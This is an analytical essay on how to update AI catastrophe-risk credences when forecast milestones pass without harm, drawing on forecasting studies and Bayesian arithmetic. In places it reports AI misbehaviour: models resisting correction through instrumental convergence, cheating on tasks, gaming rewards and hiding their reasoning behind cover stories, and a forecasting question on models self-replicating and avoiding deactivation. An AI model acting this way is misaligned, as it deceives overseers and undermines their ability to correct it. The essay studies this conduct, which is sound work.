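# How AI risk arguments should be revised when predicted milestones pass uneventfully

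## The argument, its milestones and how they can pass quietly

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who make such arguments often tie them to capability milestones, which are stated abilities that AI systems either gain or fail to gain, such as automating AI research. Some also give dates. A harm prediction is a separate claim that some damage will follow a milestone, so a forecaster can easily be right about the milestone and wrong about the damage.

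A quiet outcome occurs when a predicted date passes without the capability, or when the capability arrives without the predicted harm. There have been many quiet outcomes by now. Some dates have slipped, and AI systems have acquired abilities that people once listed as warning signs, but no catastrophe has followed. People may take this record as a refutation or, if they are already worried, dismiss it as irrelevant because the dangerous systems are still to come. Either reaction may be right for a particular prediction, depending on which premise of the argument it tested.

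### The premises

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) set out the standard argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI to look for weaknesses in it. Each step is conditional. If people build superhuman systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, any given one will probably be goal-directed. If goal-directed superhuman systems exist, the outcomes they aim at will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". If most of them have bad goals, they will be able to take control of the future, which will then very likely be bad.

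The claim that anyone will build such systems at all is hidden in the first "if". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, bring it into the open as one of only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Since capability milestones bear mostly on this claim, it is worth adding to Grace's version, which then runs as follows:

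1. Capability: people will build AI systems more capable than the most capable humans, and these systems will pursue goals.
2. Aims: the systems' goals will differ from human goals badly enough that achieving them would be a disaster for people.
3. Power: the systems will be able to act on those goals even if people try to stop them.

Grace lists reasons for each. Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies have a motive to build them, and training may produce them unintentionally. As for the systems' aims, nobody knows a reliable way to give a powerful system a specific goal, and a goal can look fine for a while before it turns out badly. For example, a system that only maximises a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had gathered enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues,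 2025) adds the thesis of instrumental convergence, that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with nearly any final goal. A system with slightly wrong goals would therefore have a reason to resist correction.

Grace gives two routes to the power premise, either of which would be enough for the argument. AI might become overwhelmingly capable in a short time, perhaps by improving itself, or it might gradually accumulate money and influence until people no longer decide much. The gradual route matters a good deal when learning from quiet outcomes, because it could include a long period without dramatic events.

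Grace also thinks the power premise is weaker than it looks. Human power comes largely from shared knowledge and coordination, so a machine somewhat cleverer than one person is not necessarily more powerful than a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Corporations are also a problem for the argument, because they pursue goals that differ from most people's, can do things no individual can, and seek power, yet few people expect them to end the world. A defender can reply that corporations consist of humans, who restrain them from the inside. In Grace's view, the argument then has to state this difference and rely on it.

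The power premise also covers more than raw ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires anyone who argues for existential risk to explain why safeguards would fail and how the damage would become permanent when survivors might still recover. Evidence can bear on either point without bearing on AI systems' goals.

The misuse version of the argument drops the machine's goals altogether. The closest thing to a standard statement is the "catastrophic tools" entry in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which has three premises:

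1. Some technologies other than AI would pose a risk to humanity if anyone developed them.
2. AI will markedly speed up their development.
3. AI will markedly widen access to them.

Engineered pathogens are the usual example. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed a drug-design system to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. AI Impacts lists two objections: developing a terrible technology does not make its use highly likely, and technologies terrible enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with advanced AI. The first objection concerns a premise missing from the list, that somebody who gains access to the technology will use it. The misuse version requires only a system that supplies whatever a would-be attacker lacks, which need not be superhuman. It can therefore be properly tested at a lower level of capability,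 and an uneventful outcome may count against it sooner.

Experts disagree about these premises. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine-learning training or experience. About half (51%) agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, so the percentages are a poor guide to the profession. The pattern of answers is more useful. Respondents fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. People who doubted one premise tended to doubt related ones, although the premises are logically separate.

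*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that speakers on opposing sides of the AI risk debate rarely differed over current facts. They differed over forecasts and over what causes what. The study used language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree about the state of the technology. They disagree about questions such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. When a milestone's date arrives, the forecast can be checked, so disagreement over forecasts should shrink, but disagreement over causes may remain.

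### Four quiet outcomes

Suppose first that the date passes and the capability has not arrived. This tests the capability premise, mainly its timing. A forecaster who expected automated AI research by a given year, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, has learned something about the speed of progress but next to nothing about what goals a capable system would have. The delay also doesn't show that the capability will never arrive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe two "survival stories" in which the capability premise fails, one because scientific barriers stop progress and the other because humanity bans the research. In either story, the obstacle would have to last for the few thousand years they consider. A missed date is some evidence for scientific barriers, but it fits a modest delay just as well.

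If the capability arrives and no harm follows, the outcome tests the aims and power premises only jointly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne picture safety as slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if the holes in every slice line up, so one sound slice is enough to stop it. We therefore can't tell from survival alone whether the systems had harmless goals or whether people would have caught and disabled the ones that did not.

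The absence of catastrophe doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but an observer could look for more specific signs. For nearly every gap in the argument, Grace sketched what the world might look like if that gap mattered. If AI learns human values about as well as it learns faces, then "we basically get what we trained for". If systems are only loosely goal-directed, some try to make Walmart profitable, but none shows signs of trying to reorganise the universe around it. If intelligence brings less power than people assume, AI does impressive work that many buyers use, and the proceeds go to its human owners. Grace warns, though, that as systems in this last world become more powerful, they might take power in the long run if nothing else changes. A quiet year there could mean that the premise about power is false, or that it is true but has yet to take effect.

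Harm can also be smaller than predicted or take a different form. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that fraud, fabricated information and cyberattacks involving AI are now frequent, while biological misuse has not shown up in real incidents in the same way. These findings support the misuse version's claim that people who gain access to a harmful tool will use it. They don't settle whether AI can make up for a lack of laboratory skill, and the premises about catastrophic technologies depend on that.

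The misalignment version, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, can also get a mixed result. One of Grace's objections is that small differences between AI and human goals may be tolerable, since humans differ from one another and mostly manage. A run of minor incidents in which systems cheat on tasks would confirm that their aims differ from ours, but would count modestly against the claim that they differ badly enough for disaster. If the forecaster never stated how much harm to expect, it is hard to decide afterwards whether such a run was a partial hit or a miss.

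In another case, the capability arrives after people have taken precautions. Madison Mills of Axios reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the company delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. If nothing goes wrong with that model, the delay may have prevented a disaster, or there may have been none to prevent. We would expect an uneventful outcome either way, so seeing one does little to show which explanation is right. It does bear on the safeguards part of the power premise, because someone who thought safeguards would fail at this level of capability has seen them apparently hold, or at least not visibly fail. Precaution can also influence what people decide to build. In one of Grace's sketches, safety concerns reduce the demand for agent-like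 systems, and companies easily make something else.

### Revising a degree of belief

A probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, or credence, because there are no past cases of advanced AI arriving on a planet from which to calculate a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences to betting. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in a claim should be willing to pay $20 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but the same idea applies. Credences must be consistent with one another, and they should change in a definite way when evidence comes in.

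Bayes' rule gives the change. Its most convenient form uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. Writing H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The first bracketed term is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as a measure of how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

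As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk argument is sound, which is odds of 1 to 4. They think an approaching milestone has a 60% chance of passing without a serious incident if the argument is sound, and a 90% chance if it is not. If the milestone passes quietly, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, so the odds fall to 1 to 6 and the credence falls to about 14%. The quiet passage is only weak evidence against the argument, because it was more likely than a serious incident whether or not the argument was sound.

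People who start with different credences will still end with different ones, and philosophers don't agree on how to choose the starting credences. Some allow any consistent set, while others want belief spread evenly unless there is a reason to favour one possibility. A low starting credence can also stay low after strong evidence. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, a sign ten times more likely in people with a disease raises the chance of that disease from 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 1,500. In much of science, opponents can at least agree on the likelihood ratio, since the experiment fixes how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Such agreement is less likely for AI risk. If the disagreement is largely causal, as Koçak and colleagues found, the two sides will also disagree about how probable a quiet outcome was.

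One constraint binds them all the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, named it in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before the evidence comes in, the average of the credences a person might end up with, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the credence that person holds now:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The invented numbers are consistent with this principle. The overall chance of a quiet passage was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 84%. In the other 16% of cases there is a serious incident, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4, which would raise the credence from 20% to 50%. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.84 × 14.3% + 0.16 × 50%, which equals the original 20% because the large but unlikely rise offsets the small but likely fall.

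If seeing something would raise an estimate, failing to see it must lower the estimate, even if only a little. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule is the witch trial, in which a wicked life was treated as proof of guilt and so was a virtuous one, because witches were thought to feign virtue. Someone who would have cited a serious AI accident as support for the risk argument has to become somewhat less confident in it when the accident does not happen. Likewise, sceptics who lower their estimate after each quiet year must be prepared to raise it after a bad one, and by more if they thought bad years were unlikely.

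"The capability arrived and nothing happened" contains two observations, and the rule applies to each. The arrival supports the capability premise, while the absence of harm counts against the aims premise, the power premise or both. Either effect can be larger, so a person can reasonably be more worried after a quiet outcome than before it, particularly if the capability came early.

Something like this seems to have happened by late 2026. AI has passed many hard capability milestones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. No catastrophe has occurred. Yet Mills, drawing on more than two dozen unnamed sources, reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models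 can be safely released. The report is weak evidence about the average employee, because the most alarmed people may be the most likely to talk to a reporter and "many" is not a count. The sources' reasons are more informative. They say that the models get better at gaming their rewards as they grow more capable, and that the models hide their reasoning or offer a cover story in its place. These observations bear on the aims premise and on safeguards, for which the main evidence had been the lack of a catastrophe. The same sources say that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, so the power premise has not yet been tested under the hardest conditions. To a critic, the employees' worry can look unfalsifiable because it grows whether or not anything goes wrong. The employees can answer this only if they would have been less afraid of models that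 were easy to monitor and did as they were told.

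## Stating what was predicted and what would count against it

Before the next model arrives, we should ask those employees what would reassure them, because afterwards it is easy to remember having expected whatever happened. Any prediction about AI should likewise be made specific in advance, but most public statements are too vague to score. To make one testable, we need to know what event would count, by what date, how likely the speaker thought it was, and what conditions the speaker attached. We also need to know whether the speaker was warning that something might happen or forecasting that it probably would.

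Harm is usually the hardest event to define. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) wanted to ask whether AI would cause two disasters of growing size by 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, had to kill 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. A fall in share prices would not count as damage. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel believed the event would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence was possible without them, but a terrorist's pathogen would count if AI had made it much more dangerous than anything the terrorist could otherwise have obtained. Without these details, people could argue for years about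 whether a given disaster was the predicted one.

A conditional prediction goes untested if its condition isn't met. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked how likely it was that AI progress would run at least three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at AI research by 2027. If AI doesn't match them by then, we learn nothing about whether the forecasters who expected a tripling were right.

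### Warnings and forecasts

If a predicted event doesn't happen, that counts much more against someone who gave it an 80% chance than against someone who gave it 5%, since at 5%, nothing should happen 19 times out of 20. A 5% chance of disaster is well worth warning about, but such a warning also suits people who want to avoid being wrong, particularly if they never state the probability.

There are two ways to test warnings. The first is to count them together. If someone gives twenty independent warnings at 5% each, there is a 36% chance that none comes true, so that outcome would not discredit the estimates. With sixty such warnings, the chance is below 5%, and the estimates start to look too high. Warnings about AI tend to share assumptions and so are not independent, which makes a run of unfulfilled warnings weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The second way is to test the mechanism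 behind a warning. A warning that AI could help novices make a pathogen implies that novices with AI would do better at the relevant laboratory work than novices without it, and researchers can test that without waiting for an attack.

Speakers often shift between predicting something and saying only that it might happen. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The first statement is a forecast, which would be wrong if AI were not writing 90% of code by September 2025. The second only raises a possibility, so almost nothing could count against it, although a headline would probably report both as predictions.

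### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In the same month, Anthropic wrote in announcing its policy recommendations to the White House that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In November 2025, the AI safety research group Redwood Research tried to turn this into a prediction that could be proved wrong, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people at most mental work. Redwood thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction at all.

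Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and able to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood inferred three abilities from this description. Powerful AI could do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people do it now. It could do virtually all the research that people can do remotely for any given company in most scientific fields. It could also do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Redwood treated the first ability as the minimum, because AI companies will automate their own research as soon as they can and their employees will know whether it has worked. The other two could take longer to judge, since an AI system needs time to learn a particular job and the strongest systems may stay inside the AI companies.

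Redwood took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year or, read charitably, the first half. So the prediction is clearly false if AI obviously has none of these abilities at the start of July 2027.

The probability was harder to determine. The announcement uses "we expect", which sounds like more than 50%. The formal submission uses "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is compatible with 25%. Amodei's original essay makes an even weaker claim, that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. For the sake of argument, Redwood took the prediction to mean about 50%, but its own estimate was 6%.

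The choice between "expect" and "could" affects how much a miss would count against Anthropic's view of AI progress. Suppose we compare that view with Redwood's, under which a miss has a probability of 0.94. If Anthropic meant 50%, a miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.94, which roughly halves the odds that Anthropic's view is right. If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio is 0.75/0.94, and the odds fall by only about a fifth. A hit would multiply the odds by about eight in the first case and four in the second. Someone who waits until after July 2027 to choose between the two words can therefore choose how much the result counts for or against Anthropic's view.

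Redwood also wanted signs, before the deadline, of whether the prediction was on track. Anthropic had offered few, so Redwood worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. It took the sequence of events in the scenario *AI 2027* and compressed it into about 60% of the original time. This assumes fairly smooth progress, without a sudden breakthrough at the end.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do inside an AI company |
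|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | No longer applicable | Virtually all research engineering |
| March 2027 | No longer applicable | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

Redwood expected December 2026 to look roughly like the table's first row, mainly because the length of software tasks that AI can complete had been growing along a steady trend, and the table required much faster growth. Redwood wrote that if June 2026 matched the table, it would raise its estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. It also wrote that if 2026 went as Redwood expected, Anthropic should admit the error and give more weight to the trend. Redwood itself would then expect powerful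 AI slightly later, but would be more confident that current methods would produce it within 15 years.

These are good tests, but one has already proved hard to apply. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gathered estimates of how much AI was speeding up coding. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 averaged 4 times. The update's own estimate was 2 times. Redwood's June milestone of almost 3 falls within this range, and Redwood's measure also covers design work and meetings, so either side could claim that the June results supported its view. Task length is a better test, since an evaluator can measure it directly. A scenario with many dated events can also be scored by degree. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated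 that real events were moving about 65% as fast as those in *AI 2027*.

### Asking both sides to choose the test

Redwood had to guess what Anthropic would accept as evidence. It would be better for the two sides of a dispute to choose the evidence together, and the Forecasting Research Institute arranged this over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 22 participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Eleven were worried about AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

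Rosenberg and colleagues had both camps estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned camp's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to the concerned camp's fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

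Participants could summarise the opposing arguments well, which suggests the camps understood each other. They also mostly agreed that very capable AI is coming. Both camps gave a median probability of around 90% that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned 37 into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and how a yes would change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. These answers also determine the effect of a no, because the estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by the probability of each, must average to the current estimate.

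The crux that did most to bring opponents together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. That conclusion would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

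The effect on disagreement is easiest to see in the pair the study used as its typical case, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who are 22.7 percentage points apart. After a yes, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. After a no, the concerned participant would come down to 19.4%, and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. If the chance of a yes is set at 22%, a compromise between their two views, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

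So this pair will come to agree only if evaluators look for these abilities until 2030 and do not find them. In that case, the worried person becomes less worried, by an amount stated in advance. Most participants in public arguments about AI have committed themselves to less than this.

Still, 5% is not much for the best crux. A crux would do far more between two people, one at 1% and one at 40%, who agreed that catastrophe is very likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They would disagree only about growth, and by 2030 they would know who was right. The study's camps instead disagreed about what happens later. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Someone who thinks the dangerous period is centuries away would expect a quiet 2030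 whether the future is safe or not.

A sceptic's low starting estimate also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%. The study's 5% figure is for a single question. The study didn't measure the combined effect of several surprises, which might be larger.

The camps disagreed partly because they trusted different kinds of reasoning. Sceptics thought humanity would die out only if a long series of things went wrong, which rarely happens, while concerned participants thought a long series of things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study fairly asked whether the concerned camp, which put more trust in many-step arguments, does so on most subjects or only on AI. If only on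 AI, that trust may be special pleading.

At least one of the 37 questions appears to have been answered already. The question was whether AI would, by 2030, be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, and the proof that an Anthropic mathematician presented in November 2026, using an unreleased version of Claude, fits the question's wording, though the study leaves the formal ruling to a panel. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave a yes a 10% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. The concerned camp's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% given a yes and 23.75% given a no, and the sceptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%. By these estimates, a milestone that both camps thought unlikely should barely change either camp's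 view of the risk. Anyone from either camp who now treats the proof as a turning point has changed their mind about what such a proof means. They should explain why, and they may have a good reason, perhaps that the proof came three years before the deadline.

Rosenberg and Karger (2025) published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle, which originally referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, now refers to its "limits".

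### How much a question is worth

To compare cruxes, the institute needed a measure of how much a person should expect to learn from each one. It uses the value of information, which allows for both the size of a possible change of mind and the chance of it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, set it out in an appendix. If U is the ultimate question (here, whether AI causes human extinction by 2100) and C is a yes to the possible crux, then:

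VOI = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not-C) × D[P(U given not-C), P(U)]

D measures how far a new estimate q is from an old estimate p. Its usual name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for a yes-or-no question it is:

D[q, p] = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms give more weight to changes in small probabilities. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk, and the institute thinks this often matters more than going from 15% to 18%.

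Suppose someone's estimate is 20%, and the answer to a question will move it to 26% or 14%, each equally likely. With logarithms to base 10:

- For a rise to 26%, D = 0.26 × log(0.26/0.20) + 0.74 × log(0.74/0.80) = 0.0046.
- For a fall to 14%, D = 0.14 × log(0.14/0.20) + 0.86 × log(0.86/0.80) = 0.0053.
- The value of information is half of each, or about 0.0049.

We can judge this number by comparing it with the most that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% could learn, which is the value of being told for certain whether it will happen. That maximum is 0.217, so this question is worth about 2.3% of it. A shift of six points either way leaves nearly all of the uncertainty in place, though it may feel like a serious change of mind. The best real cruxes are worth about as much. The concerned camp's highest-ranked question due by 2030, whether leading alignment researchers would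 halve their own estimates, was worth 2.4% to its median member.

Suppose a much more dramatic event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the same person's estimate from 20% to 80%. A question about that event is worth only about 1.7% of the maximum, because the event almost certainly won't happen and its absence would barely lower the estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. They are worth watching for, but a person who names only red flags as tests will learn almost nothing in a year when none occurs.

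McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds. They asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, but interviewees tended to drift towards dramatic, unlikely ones. The team wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters rated them. The team then compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if the two sets were equally informative).

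One of the best questions, worth 3.55% of the maximum, was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year, or keep 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best popular question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, was worth 0.28%. The study had only eight raters, who were already fairly sceptical about AI risk. Popular questions are also easy to beat, since people mostly write them because the events are interesting in themselves. But public arguments about whether AI is becoming dangerous tend to focus on those events, and the study suggests that many of them have little bearing on it.

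The formula depends on people's estimates, which can be unreliable. After ten minutes on the question about two growing disasters, concerned participants in the earlier study gave a median estimate of 37% for existential catastrophe if the disasters happened. After about an hour, their median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters, perhaps because they had thought about how governments would react. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. If people cannot say whether a disaster would make them more or less worried, a calculation based on their answers should not be given much weight.

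### Questions that move nobody

The answers to six of the 37 questions would not have changed the median member's estimate in either camp. These questions included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year to 2030, whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, and whether AI would write successful apps and academic review articles on its own. More than half of the participants in both camps saw no clear link between 4% growth and the risk, although economic growth is a common topic in arguments about AI. Some pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

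A question may also be uninformative because people already expect the answer. In the survey by METR and the institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters said they would learn little from AI outscoring people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, since many expected this by 2027. Success at open-ended projects that take a researcher a month would tell the superforecasters more. Their median chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 rose from 8% to 18% when they supposed that AI could do such projects, while the experts' median barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%.

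The experts and superforecasters agreed about the milestone but still disagreed about the harm. For each of four extreme social upheavals, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, and supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. A test that settles an argument about capability may not settle the argument about danger, so each argument needs its own test.

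Wording can also make a question less useful. Both camps cared whether AI systems would seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their final goal, but neither camp's median moved on a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this. One concerned participant thought it was too easy to demonstrate. A sceptic expected such papers and thought they would mean only that people would not trust AI to act on its own. The METR crux covers a similar topic and did far better, probably because it requires the abilities to work in realistic conditions.

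### Criteria rewritten after the result

The opposite failure is to have a good test and then change it after the result is known. A worried person who predicted powerful AI by a date that has passed can decide that "powerful" always meant something stronger. A sceptic who said that no machine would prove a famous conjecture can decide, after one does, that proving conjectures never required real intelligence. Ceasing to mention a prediction has the same effect. A reader commenting on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* noticed that Anthropic's date had become more definite for a while and then mostly disappeared from its posts, and guessed that the company would either update the prediction or quietly drop it.

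People can do this without meaning to. In the 2023 study, concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. Within weeks, a few of them had lowered their estimates substantially because policymakers were paying attention to AI. They may have been right to, but their earlier statements were a poor guide to what would change their estimates, and nobody would have noticed this without the study's record.

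Deciding who will judge is as important as writing down the test. For a question on AI regulation, the institute planned to settle disputes with a panel with equal numbers of referrals from each camp. For another question, on whether anyone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the concerned camp would choose the experts. A yes would cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Sceptics may have thought alignment theory irrelevant, but they were also unlikely to be persuaded by judges the other side had chosen. Before settling on the wording, McCaslin and colleagues' question writers also tried to imagine how a question could resolve yes without anything important having happened, or miss the important event when it did happen.

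Some criteria turn out to be bad and should be replaced, but the honest course is to record the verdict under the original wording first. It also helps to ask whether the person proposing the change would have wanted it if the result had gone the other way. Redwood Research believed that Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code had failed, which suited its own case for slower progress. It still argued that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure, because Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably writing most of their code. This criticism is more credible from Redwood than it would have been from Anthropic, because Redwood was discarding a result in its own favour.

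## How far a quiet outcome should lower the risk estimate

A milestone that passes quietly is stronger evidence against a confident forecast of harm than against a cautious warning. The difference grows quickly when several milestones in a row pass quietly.

### Three quiet milestones

Take two hypotheses that seem equally likely. Under the dangerous one, every milestone brings the same chance of disaster, h. Under its rival, there is no chance of disaster at all. The name for h is the hazard, which means the chance that an event happens at the next step, given that it has not happened yet. The rival makes a quiet milestone certain, while the dangerous hypothesis gives it a probability of 1 − h, so each quiet milestone has a likelihood ratio of 1 − h. After n of them:

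odds on the dangerous hypothesis = starting odds × (1 − h)^n

Suppose h is 2% and the odds start at 1 to 1. Three quiet milestones multiply the odds by 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.941, so the probability falls from 50% to 0.941/1.941, or 48.5%. If h is 50%, the multiplier is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, and the probability falls to 0.125/1.125, or about 11%.

| Chance of disaster at each milestone | Credence after 1 quiet milestone | After 3 | After 10 |
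|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 42.2% | 25.9% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

It would take 103 quiet milestones to lower the odds of the hypothesis that each milestone carries a 2% chance of disaster as much as three lower the odds of the 50% hypothesis. The update is smaller still if the rival hypothesis also allows for some danger. Starting from even odds against a rival that gives a 1% chance per milestone, three quiet milestones lower the probability of the 2% hypothesis only to 49.2%. A rival that gives no chance of disaster gains the most from each quiet milestone, but a single disaster would refute it.

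For practical purposes, we usually want to know the chance that the next milestone goes badly, which is the credence in the dangerous hypothesis multiplied by its hazard. With the 2% hypothesis, that chance barely falls, from 1% to 0.97%. With the 50% hypothesis, it falls from 25% to 5.6%, which is still nearly six times 0.97%. Someone who has mostly stopped believing an alarming forecast may therefore have more reason to take precautions than someone who still half believes a mild one.

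### Warnings on the way to a threshold

The 2% figure comes from Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a blog post about people who treat every past warning as a failed prediction. In one of its examples, the war in Ukraine, people who feared escalation may have meant only that each new kind of American weapon brought a 2% chance of a tactical nuclear strike. Three kinds delivered without a strike hardly count against that estimate, but some commentators argued that the fears had been proved wrong because Vladimir Putin had not started a world war over the weapons.

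The post opens with a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, so the doctor advises against going any higher. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient then decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned only that some dose might kill and that nobody knew which.

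Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not count as a failed prediction. This is slightly too strong, because by the arithmetic above it counts as a very small failure, and enough small failures add up.

Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake about AI. In the post's version of the debate, safety advocates worried about models trained with 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of training), then 10^24, then 10^25. Each generation turned out to be safe, and critics decided the advocates were oversensitive. Alexander replies that AI will surely become dangerous at some level, so each new level is worth checking, even though the first few checks will probably find nothing.

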